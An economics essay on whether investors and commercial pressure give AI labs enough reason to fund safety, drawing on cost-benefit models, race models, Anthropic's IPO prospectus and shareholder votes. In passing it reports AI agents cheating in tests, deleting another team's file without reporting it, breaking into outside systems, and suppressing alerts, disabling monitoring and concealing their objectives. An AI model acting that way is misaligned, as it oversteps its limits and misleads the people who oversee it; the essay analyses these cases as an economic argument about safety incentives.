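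Customers want reliable agents and investors dislike incidents, but this commercial pressure may not deliver alignment without any reform. OpenAI's and Anthropic's low cheating rates fit the view that it will. But Google and SpaceXAI also need customers, and each has released a model that cheated in more than half its runs.

A customer also pays only to avoid harm that it notices and bears. In a Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. Whoever asked for the space got it, and if the file had belonged to someone outside the customer's organization, the customer might have had no complaint.

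Customers also have little influence over models they don't use. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A lab may fear lawsuits over such a model, but making the model safer during testing wins the lab few sales.

Much therefore depends on whether the methods that make products reliable also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and there are good reasons to think they do. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misaligned behavior. If small-scale cheating leads to worse behavior, a lab that removes it to please customers also makes its models less dangerous.

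Businesses have good reason to pay for routine monitoring of AI agents to protect their files, and that monitoring may also help with alignment. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases of agents exceeding their instructions or deceiving users, some almost as severe as an agent setting up an unauthorized copy of itself would be. No agent in the collection managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

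Gray Swan's other tests point weakly in the same direction. Attackers seeking help with biological weapons got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra in 2.9% of single attempts and those of Gemini 4 Neon in 6.2%, so Astra, which cheated less, also resisted misuse better. But training a model to refuse such requests differs from training it not to cheat, and few customers pay for refusals. Astra's developer may have tried harder at both, perhaps out of conviction or fear of regulators.

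The reassuring record in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* may not last. If a lab trains away only the cheating it can detect, the cheating that remains may be harder to detect. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and later published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

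Rare failures are also harder to reduce than common errors, because developers have fewer examples to learn from and can't as easily measure whether a fix works. In Tsoy's formula, if β is 0.5, halving the accident cost takes four times as much effective safety data, and cutting it to a thousandth takes a million times as much. A business might be content with halving it, but preventing a disaster that must never happen may require the larger reduction or a different method altogether. Customers can't tell from ordinary use whether the lab has succeeded.

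Product work probably reduces catastrophic risk, especially when a dangerous failure has a common, milder form that customers complain about. It helps least with a model that behaves well whenever anyone can check.

### Labs that lose money with investors' consent

Investors who have agreed to fund years of losses put little pressure on a lab's managers over this year's earnings, though they may still press for growth and launches. This narrows the case for myopia, because unreliable agents eventually slow growth too. Myopia would most threaten work whose benefits come only after the next fundraising round.

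## How much of an AI catastrophe a lab's investors would bear

Few customers pay a lab to prevent catastrophes, so the money for that work depends largely on how much of the loss the lab's investors would bear. Estimating their share requires knowing what avoiding a catastrophe is worth to them and what it is worth to everyone.

### What everyone would pay to avoid extinction

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and reducing the chance that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, after a period of perhaps ten years. A dollar spent on safety is a dollar less to enjoy now, but it improves the odds of being alive to enjoy everything later. Spending should rise until the two effects balance, which happens when

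s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the fraction of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so V, the ratio of the two, is about 180. For a rough estimate, Jones uses cautious values for the other two terms, 0.01 for η and 1% for δ. Multiplying the three implies that the country should spend roughly 1.8% of GDP, or about $1,500 per person, each year.

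Jones's full model calculates the effectiveness of spending, η, instead of assuming it. In the baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and further spending would achieve less and less. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This share of GDP is much higher than 1.8% because η is about 0.28 instead of 0.01.

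Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including a risk between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs it was zero. In those runs the risk was so small, or so hard to reduce, that even the first dollar was better spent on something else. Lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to reduce optimal spending to zero.

These figures count only people alive now. If Jones's typical person also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. The model also has no externality, because one person stands for the whole of society and so receives the full benefit of what they spend. A lab does not receive the full benefit of its spending, and Jones ends by saying that the labs' actions have "huge externalities".

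### Objections to Jones's figures

The economist Joshua Gans, who has discussed the paper, thinks that the only known way to reduce the danger is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He argues that this value also makes people safer. He is responding to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone because it believes that people threaten its existence. Gans argues that people have little reason to threaten something so useful, so the AI would have little reason to attack.

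This deals with only one route to disaster. An AI system with badly chosen goals could be dangerous without fearing anyone, and malicious people could use a system that has no goals of its own. Gans wants more attention paid to the second danger. The refusal to slow down shows what the people in charge are choosing, but they might make the same choice if AI were a bad bet for society and a good one for them.

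Gans also reports a challenge from Judy Chevalier, who inferred a value of about $750,000 per life from what society spends on protection against asteroids. With that value in Jones's baseline, optimal spending falls to zero. But society may be neglecting asteroids, in which case its spending on them is a poor guide to how much people value their lives.

### What extinction would cost the shareholders

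Suppose a safety project would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage point. If each life is valued at $10 million, the project is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion to all 340 million.

Extinction would make a lab's shares worthless. If the lab is valued at $1.75 trillion, roughly what Anthropic was worth after its first day on the stock market, then cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.1% of that to its shareholders, or $1.75 billion.

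The comparison assumes that shareholders care only about the money they have in this lab and judge a gamble by its average result. It also treats the lab's market value as its worth if everyone survives. If the share price already reflected a 10% chance of extinction, the shareholders' figure would rise slightly, to $1.94 billion. The public's figure leaves out future generations and the roughly 7.8 billion people outside the United States, who would add nearly $8 trillion if valued at just $1 million each.

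On these assumptions, investors receive about 0.05% of the benefit, or one dollar in every 1,900. That is far less than the 1% they received even in the earlier model of a lab whose work almost entirely protects outsiders. The dispute over the value of life matters much less here than it did for Jones. If a life is valued at Chevalier's $750,000, the project is still worth $255 billion to Americans, and investors still receive less than 1% of the benefit.

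Yet $1.75 billion would pay for a great deal of research. Fully informed investors would approve any project that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points for less than that, and they would pay up to $17.5 billion for a cut of one percentage point. With the earlier illustrative numbers, a myopic manager would want $2.50 of benefit for every hidden dollar spent, so would pay at most $700 million for the 0.1-point cut. Myopia would therefore stop a $1 billion project that achieved this cut. Even informed investors would refuse to pay $100 billion for it, although the public would gain 34 times the cost.

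In practice, nobody can show investors that a project cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points rather than a hundredth of that. A lab's investors could therefore turn down work that would benefit them because they can't tell it from work that wouldn't.

### Developers and investors would die too

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, the people who run and fund the labs would lose their lives as well as their shares, so they may already seem to have enough reason to prevent it.

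But someone who dies in a catastrophe bears only one person's share of it. If ten people run a lab and each values their own life at $10 million, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100,000 to them in total. If they each valued their life at $1 billion, it would be worth $10 million, which is still tiny compared with $3.4 trillion.

The objection is stronger for small shareholders, because there are so many of them. Someone with $10,000 in a lab's shares would lose $1,000 if the lab spent a tenth of its value on safety. If that spending cut the risk by 0.1 percentage point, the reduction would be worth $10,000 to that person. If millions of such people voted on the budget with their own lives in mind, they might approve far more than $1.75 billion.

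A lab's share price does not show its managers how much investors would personally suffer in an AI catastrophe. People face the same danger whether or not they own the shares, so a buyer will pay for the lab's profits but not for the safety it provides. Each investor does best by owning a lab that spends little on safety while other labs' owners pay for the precautions, which economists call free riding. Most small investors also hold shares through funds, whose managers' job is to earn them a return.

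*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that competition could keep labs racing even if everyone involved saw the danger and would gladly give up wealth to reduce it. An employee who quits in protest will be replaced by someone almost as good. One reader replied that a chief executive, who decides how the money is spent, has much more control than an employee, and asked why a chief executive who wanted to survive would keep putting money into more capable models.

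Whether an executive would accept a pause that loses them money depends on how much one lab can change the total risk. Suppose a long pause would cost an executive $1 billion of their $5 billion in shares. If rivals carry on and the pause lowers the chance of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, few people would give up $1 billion for such a small gain in their own chance of survival, however rich they were. If the pause lowered the chance of extinction by five points, most people probably would, since they would still have $4 billion to live on.

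So the personal stake matters most when one lab is far ahead, or when all labs would stop together. This may explain why a lab's chief scientist can want the industry to slow down while his own lab speeds up. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for an industry slowdown. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

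People exposed to a risk aren't always careful about it, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which unsafe development was faster but added to the player's own risk. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk or their attitude to it. The players were not risking their lives, so the result may not carry over to extinction. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that government officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

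### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

Most catastrophes would leave survivors who could sue. But even if courts held a lab liable for all the harm it caused, its investors would normally lose no more than their stake in it, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and the law normally protects its shareholders' other property.

In the 1980s, the legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed the judgment-proof problem, which arises when a firm causes more harm than its assets can cover. The firm can lose only its assets, so it takes the same care to avoid a harm far larger than its assets as it would to avoid one equal to them. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave to its victims.

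The table shows the value of cutting the chance of a disaster by one percentage point if courts hold the lab liable for all the damage and it pays at once.

| Total damage | Worth to everyone | Worth to investors in a $1.75 trillion lab | Worth to investors in a $50 billion lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $17.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
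| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $17.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Liability makes the larger lab bear the full loss in the first row but only a small share of it in the third. The smaller lab bears only a twentieth of the loss even in the first row, so a young company with a dangerous model has much less reason to be careful than a rich one with the same model.

Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the lab, investors gain nothing from making it smaller. A safeguard that limited the damage to $2 trillion instead of $10 trillion would save the public $8 trillion but save the larger lab's investors nothing. Labs might therefore neglect work on containing a disaster even more than work on preventing one.

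Market value is also a generous estimate of what victims could collect, because much of it depends on hopes of future profit that might disappear as soon as the disaster became public. Investors would still lose the money, but it wouldn't go to the victims.

### Owners of the whole market

This problem is smaller for universal owners, such as large index funds, because they lose money whenever a lab's model damages the other companies they own. They bear that loss even if no court holds the lab liable, and the lab's bankruptcy doesn't limit it.

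Roe cites the legal scholars Madison Condon and Jeffrey Gordon among the analysts who hope that such funds can overcome externalities. That hope seems more plausible for AI catastrophes than for most harms, because investors can't diversify away a loss that hits every company at once.

Suppose all listed American shares are worth $70 trillion. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $70 billion to their owners. Index funds held about 20% of the market when Roe wrote in 2022, so $14 billion of that would go to them. A fund that owned 20% of every company would also bear only 20% of the lab's safety spending, so it would want the lab to spend up to $70 billion on the cut. That is 40 times as much as investors who owned only the lab would want.

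That would be a very large improvement, but $70 billion is only 2% of the $3.4 trillion that the cut is worth to Americans. Most of what people would lose in a catastrophe is their lives, which are not part of any fund's assets.

Roe doubts that the funds' managers would act even on the incentive they do have. A manager that runs an index fund may also sell a specialized fund, such as one that holds energy shares, and a green policy would hurt that fund's customers. A technology fund would create the same conflict over AI. The manager also gains little itself. If it charges savers 0.05% a year, raising the value of their holdings by $14 billion brings it $7 million a year. And at Anthropic, no index fund could outvote the founders' company on most questions.

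Universal owners are a more promising check on disasters that mainly hurt other businesses, such as a wave of cyberattacks. Their portfolios might bear a large part of the total loss, and funds that held shares in several labs could press all of them at once.

### When rivals keep going

A lab may expect its own restraint to cost a lot while preventing little harm, like Roe's driver, whose one car makes almost no difference to the climate. If the lab then releases a model too early, its managers look impatient to outsiders, even if they are very patient.

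*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that must each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. A safe product earns a profit, but an unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the harm. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives later.

This can trap both firms, as an invented example shows. Suppose the whole market is worth 1 in each of two periods. Each product has an 80% chance of being safe. A firm that has the market to itself loses 5 if its product is unsafe, so releasing now loses it 0.2 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5). Testing always reveals an unsafe product, so a firm that waits can avoid the danger completely. The two products are similar enough that both are safe 72% of the time. If both are safe, a firm that releases first keeps 80% of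 the market.

One firm's expected profit over the two periods is then:

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Firm releases now | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested products and earn 0.34 each, though they would have earned 0.44 each if both had waited. Even investors with perfect information about the danger would tell them to release.

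With perfect testing, the result depends on how the gain from being first compares with the loss from releasing early. The gain is

δ × (chance that both products are safe) × (first firm's market share − ½)

where δ is the weight that firms give to the second period. In the example δ is 1, so the gain is 0.72 × 0.3, or about 0.22, which is more than the loss of 0.2. If the first firm kept only 70% of the market, the gain would be 0.14. Each firm would then wait if it expected the other to wait, and release if it expected the other to release. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by fear of missing out. It is possible because two firms that release together split the early loss, so each needs a gain of only 0.1. With a market share of 60%, the gain falls to 0.07 and both firms wait.

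The formula implies that patient firms race harder, because the reward for being first comes later. This is awkward for anyone who blames the race on myopia. If the firms in the table gave the second period only 40% of the weight, the gain would fall to 0.09 and both would test first. A reform that lengthened their horizons could then start a race between them.

Competition can also make firms too slow. When tests are unreliable and the products are very similar, each firm may hold back to learn from its rival's release, even though the two would earn more in total if both released. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so their model fits a damaging release better than extinction.

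Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that choose how much computing power to put into making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them is irreversible and wipes out all three. Gan calculates how much accumulated danger another month of delay must remove for a lab to accept it. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay if it removed 0.25%, just enough to make up for what they lose by waiting. A lab deciding alone would require 8.3%. Ignoring the other two labs' losses accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the difference, and the fear of losing a commercial prize to them accounts for 7.5.

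Gan chose the 7.5 rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into this research, then made the prize sensitive enough to speed to explain that share. He also took a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that chance is 25% instead, a lab demands only 1.7%, and competition for the prize explains less than half of the extra risk on average.

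One lab's restraint achieves fairly little in the model. If one of the three almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three follow the same rule, it falls to 6%. By acting alone, the lab gets about 27% of the benefit of the common rule and gives up most of its chance of winning.

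The common rule serves only the labs' financial interests, since Gan gives no weight to anyone else, but it would still lengthen the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. The argument that developers would suffer too is strongest in this case. If the labs could bind one another, their own losses might be enough to make them slow down a great deal, though still by less than the public would want.

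### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI slowed down alone. It stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new security work as bringing "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI also said it would not bill customers for the extra monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

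The other labs did not follow OpenAI in slowing down. Anthropic said it had no need to. *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Meta kept going, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement might be hard to reach.

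Later that month OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. Training restarted on 1 October.

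These pauses show that a lab will sometimes accept a real cost while its rivals keep going, but not that it was putting the public ahead of its investors. For investors who require a return of 10% a year, delaying all of a lab's profits by two weeks costs about 0.4% of its value. The delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers the chance of losing the whole company by at least 0.4 percentage points. A cautious owner could easily believe that it did, after agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated system. The August pause may have cost even less, because it covered only part of the training and customers could still use the existing models. A pause long enough to let a rival take the lead would be a much harder test of whether a lab puts the public first.

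How OpenAI's funders reacted is harder to judge, because the company had no share price to fall or rise on the news.

### The dispute over slowing down together

If the problem is collective, the obvious remedy is an agreement among the labs. By late September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. OpenAI said it would work with other labs on voluntary standards and push for international rules on when development should slow or stop. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

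On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the audits could make development safer but would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from getting ahead.

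An agreement between labs on how fast to develop AI could break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

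The subscribers' suspicion has some basis in economics. In the two-firm example, waiting together raises each firm's profit from 0.34 to 0.44, so investors would welcome the agreement even if they cared nothing about safety. Customers would go without the product for a while, but they and everyone else would avoid the catastrophes that untested products cause. A court that looked only at the companies' profits could not tell a safety agreement from an ordinary cartel.

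Gan suggests separating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. He notes that the US Department of Justice already weighs the benefits of some joint ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition. But he doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless, and *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, which favors letting labs collude, accepts that the labs could become dangerously powerful. Legal permission also wouldn't ensure that labs followed their agreements. A lab that secretly sped up after the others had slowed down would improve its chance of winning, so its rivals would need a way to check how it was using its computing power.

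## What investors do when the risk is disclosed

The case for an externality has so far rested on estimates of what investors would lose in a disaster. Those estimates assume that investors understand the danger and care only about money, but both assumptions may be wrong. Investors had an unusual chance to react to the risk in autumn 2026, when Anthropic sold $81 billion of stock after warning prospective shareholders at length that AI might endanger humanity.

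### What Anthropic told its buyers

A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus listing what could go wrong for buyers. Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). It ran to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Length is a poor measure of danger, though, since the list from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 words.

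Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it lacked proper safeguards, oversight and security. Other warnings concern existing models. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to build biological or chemical weapons, and that its safeguards "are incomplete". Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, though it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals.

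Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors can't judge what a safety budget achieves if the lab itself is losing the ability to measure alignment. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. A loss that large would probably exceed what the lab could pay too, so the victims would bear the rest.

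Anthropic told investors that an accident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Its shareholders therefore benefit from safety work at rival labs, which they don't control, and the rivals' shareholders benefit from Anthropic's.

Ortutay quotes Anthropic's belief that frontier labs "must invest in safety and alignment", but the statement doesn't commit Anthropic to spending any particular amount. The best public figure is still the 6% of research computing power that it reported for one week in July.

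### Whether safety comes before profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh other aims alongside profit. Anthropic says they must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A buyer of its stock can't tell from this requirement how much profit the directors would give up for safety.

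Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when pursuing that benefit becomes costly.

Anthropic told buyers of its shares that it would keep supporting regulation that could "slow our growth relative to competitors", as quoted in Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026). It also warned that its views on safety could bring investigations or worse treatment in government contracts, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Buyers were accepting at least some loss of profit for the sake of safety, or for the reputation that comes with it.

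Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic won't slow development on its own, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. On the first day of trading, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). An investor could reasonably have believed either account.

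In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that the prospectus covers harms only as they might become costs to Anthropic. His own register of AI risks, compiled with Oxfam, has 103 entries and records who was harmed by each. The prospectus doesn't mention one of the harms he discusses, the loss of skill among doctors and other workers who rely on AI too much. He wants the company to publish a second document about harm to everyone else.

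Chakravorti's complaint is really about the purpose of a prospectus. The law requires a company to tell investors about their own possible losses, so even perfect compliance would inform them only about their share of the harm. A second document could change investors' share, because regulators and victims would read it too. Anthropic warned of this effect, saying that regulators could use its disclosures to hold it to stricter requirements than less open rivals, and that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

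### What the share sale can tell us

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to DMNews. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

The sale shows that a lab can warn investors about catastrophe and still raise a record sum, so a manager who hides the danger for fear of losing all investors has a weak excuse. But Anthropic had been giving these warnings for years, and Nolan notes that Amodei had publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Investors learned little about his fears from the prospectus, so the sale doesn't show how they would respond to unexpected bad news.

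It also doesn't show whether they wanted Anthropic to spend more on alignment. Buyers learned of the risk without learning how much the company spends to reduce it or what another billion dollars would achieve. Nobody observed what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had promised to double its safety budget. A price of $90 would suggest that investors valued the extra work. If the price had been $75, they would probably have seen the promise as a waste of money, or as a sign that the models were more dangerous than they had thought.

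Many buyers may not have believed the warning. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and experienced investors know this. DMNews notes that some advocates of faster AI development dismiss talk of safety as marketing. A buyer who shares that view has seen the disclosure but isn't informed in the sense the test requires.

An investor who fully believed the risk disclosure might still have bought the shares. Someone who invested $10,000 supplied about one dollar in every eight million that the company raised. If they had refused, another buyer would have taken their place, and the chance of a catastrophe would have been the same. New shareholders also could not expect to set the safety budget, because the founders control most of the votes that go to stockholders generally.

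The first day's price swings are no more informative. The shares opened 34% above the offer price and then lost 13% by the close, although the risks that Anthropic described in October did not change during the day. A new stock's price moves for many reasons, so any effect of alignment spending would be hard to isolate.

An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents, testing and monitoring, and to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. His advice is a small hint that investors see safety both as protection for the business and as a possible constraint on it, as one would expect if they want some safety spending but not all that society needs.

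### Hart and Zingales on what shareholders want

Buying a share is a poor way to express a view about strangers' safety. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that shareholders have such views and that companies should ask for them. They are responding to Milton Friedman's well-known claim that a company should simply make money, because shareholders who want to do good can give their profits to charity.

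Friedman's claim holds only if charity can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings would achieve more if Walmart stopped selling the magazines than if it paid them the profits to spend on gun control. This argument seems to apply well to alignment. A shareholder can donate dividends to outside safety research, but can't use them to retrain the lab's model or add a safeguard the lab left out.

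In their theory, people put some weight on what happens to others when they feel responsible for a decision, and even a tiny weight can change how they vote. In the earlier example, investors lose $250 million on the fourth step of alignment spending. Someone who owns 1/100,000 of the lab loses $2,500, while everyone else gains a net total of about $2 billion. If that person's vote is decisive, they will approve the step as long as they value another person's dollar at more than 1/800,000 of their own.

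The larger an owner's stake, the more they must care about other people to accept the loss. Someone who owned half the lab would lose $125 million and would have to value another person's dollar at about six cents. Broad ownership therefore helps, as long as the small owners get to vote.

Selling shares in protest is much weaker than voting. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales find that voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, whereas selling and boycotts do so only if everyone is strongly socially responsible. This is because voters consider what the company should do if their vote is decisive, while sellers know that someone else will own the shares they sell.

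Investors who considered only their own returns would reject the fourth step, but the same investors might vote for it because they care about the people it protects. Shareholders could therefore want to end underinvestment even if an externality causes it. If investors in the full-information test were asked only whether they want more alignment spending, their answer might be a partial yes, and only a follow-up question about their reasons would show whether the cause was myopia or they were acting out of concern for others.

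Hart and Zingales see a limit in takeovers, because a bidder can offer a high price for a company while planning to drop its costly good behavior. Each shareholder may then sell, reasoning that one refusal wouldn't stop the deal. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay a similar example from Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He argues that Twitter's directors could not have refused so high an offer, given their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk would run the site badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests in the same situation.

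### How shareholders have voted on AI

Shareholders in listed American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, although most results are only advisory. Most proposals about AI have been requests for a company to publish a report on a risk. They are an easy test of Hart and Zingales's theory, because a report costs almost nothing.

Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its shareholder votes are the simplest to interpret. In December 2023, about 21% of votes cast supported a proposal requesting a report on AI-generated misinformation. A year later, about 36% supported one requesting a report on the risks of how the company gathers data to train AI. Poor handling of data exposes Microsoft to lawsuits, while misinformation mostly hurts other people, so the higher vote for the data report fits the view that shareholders worry more about harms that cost them money. Two votes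 in different years can't establish that, especially since different groups made the proposals.

In 2024, shareholder proposals on misinformation received about 17% of the vote at Meta and about 18% at Alphabet. Those totals understate support among ordinary shareholders, because Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin held just over half at Alphabet. If the founders voted against the proposals, more than two-fifths of the other votes cast at Meta and more than a third at Alphabet were in favor. A 2024 proposal at Amazon for a board committee to oversee AI received only about 10%.

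None of these proposals asked shareholders to give up profit for safety, and none was mainly about losing control of AI. A shareholder who cares only about money could have supported any of them to learn about hidden risks, as the myopia explanation would predict. Others may have voted no because they thought the company already published enough. The votes show that a sizeable minority of shareholders wants more information, but they don't show what those shareholders would do with it.

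Large funds hold much of the remaining vote, and the biggest ones rarely support such proposals on any subject. Vanguard backed none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in 2024, saying that many were too prescriptive or didn't address a financially material risk. BlackRock backed about 4% that year and fewer than 2% in the year to June 2025. Both run index funds that hold shares in most large firms, so if universal owners were already restraining harmful companies, we should see some sign of it in these votes.

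Hart and Zingales could reply that fund managers cast the votes, not the savers whose money they manage. A saver who would accept a slightly lower return for safer AI usually has no way to tell the fund. Vanguard's objection about financial materiality addresses almost the same question as the full-information test, but Vanguard answers that question on its customers' behalf.

American regulators have also made newer votes harder to compare with older ones. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission made it easier for companies to keep social proposals off the ballot. That November it said it would stop ruling on most companies' requests to exclude proposals during the coming season, which left companies freer to decide which ones to exclude. A change in average support in 2025 or 2026 could therefore come from a change in which proposals reached shareholders.

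### What people will pay for other people's benefit

Experiments can measure individual investors' preferences directly, with real money at stake. In *The Moral Preferences of Investors*, Jean-François Bonnefon, Augustin Landier, Parinitha Sastry and David Thesmar sold participants shares in invented companies that gave different amounts to charity or took money from it. Participants offered about 70 cents more for a share when the company gave an extra dollar per share to charity, and about 90 cents less when it took a dollar per share from charity.

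Those are large amounts. If a lab's investors felt the same about the people its models might harm, they would pay for the fourth step in the example. It brings investors $750 million directly and gives outsiders $2.25 billion, which the investors would value at almost $1.6 billion. The total is far more than the $1 billion cost. They would also pay for the fifth step but not the sixth, so they would choose the social optimum.

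Unfortunately, another part of the experiment makes this less likely. For some participants, the charity received the money only if they bought the share. For others, it received the money either way. If people had wanted to help the charity, the first group should have paid more, but it didn't. Participants seem to have wanted to own a generous company, whether or not their purchase caused any good. Such an investor would want to own a careful lab but might have little interest in making a careless one safer.

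Payments in this experiment grew in proportion to the donation. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2023), Florian Heeb, Julian Kölbel, Falko Paetzold and Stefan Zeisberger found no such proportional increase among more than 500 experienced private investors. Those offered an investment that saved half a tonne of carbon dioxide would pay about $45 extra for it, while those offered one that saved five tonnes would pay about $49. The benefit was ten times as large, but the 9% difference in payment was not statistically significant. People who described themselves as dedicated impact investors behaved similarly.

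The unit of measurement may be part of the explanation. A dollar given to charity is easy to compare with the price of a share, but few people know whether half a tonne of carbon dioxide is a lot. When Heeb and his co-authors let investors compare several sustainable investments side by side, they did pay more for the better ones, but how much they paid depended on how the investments ranked rather than on how much good each one did.

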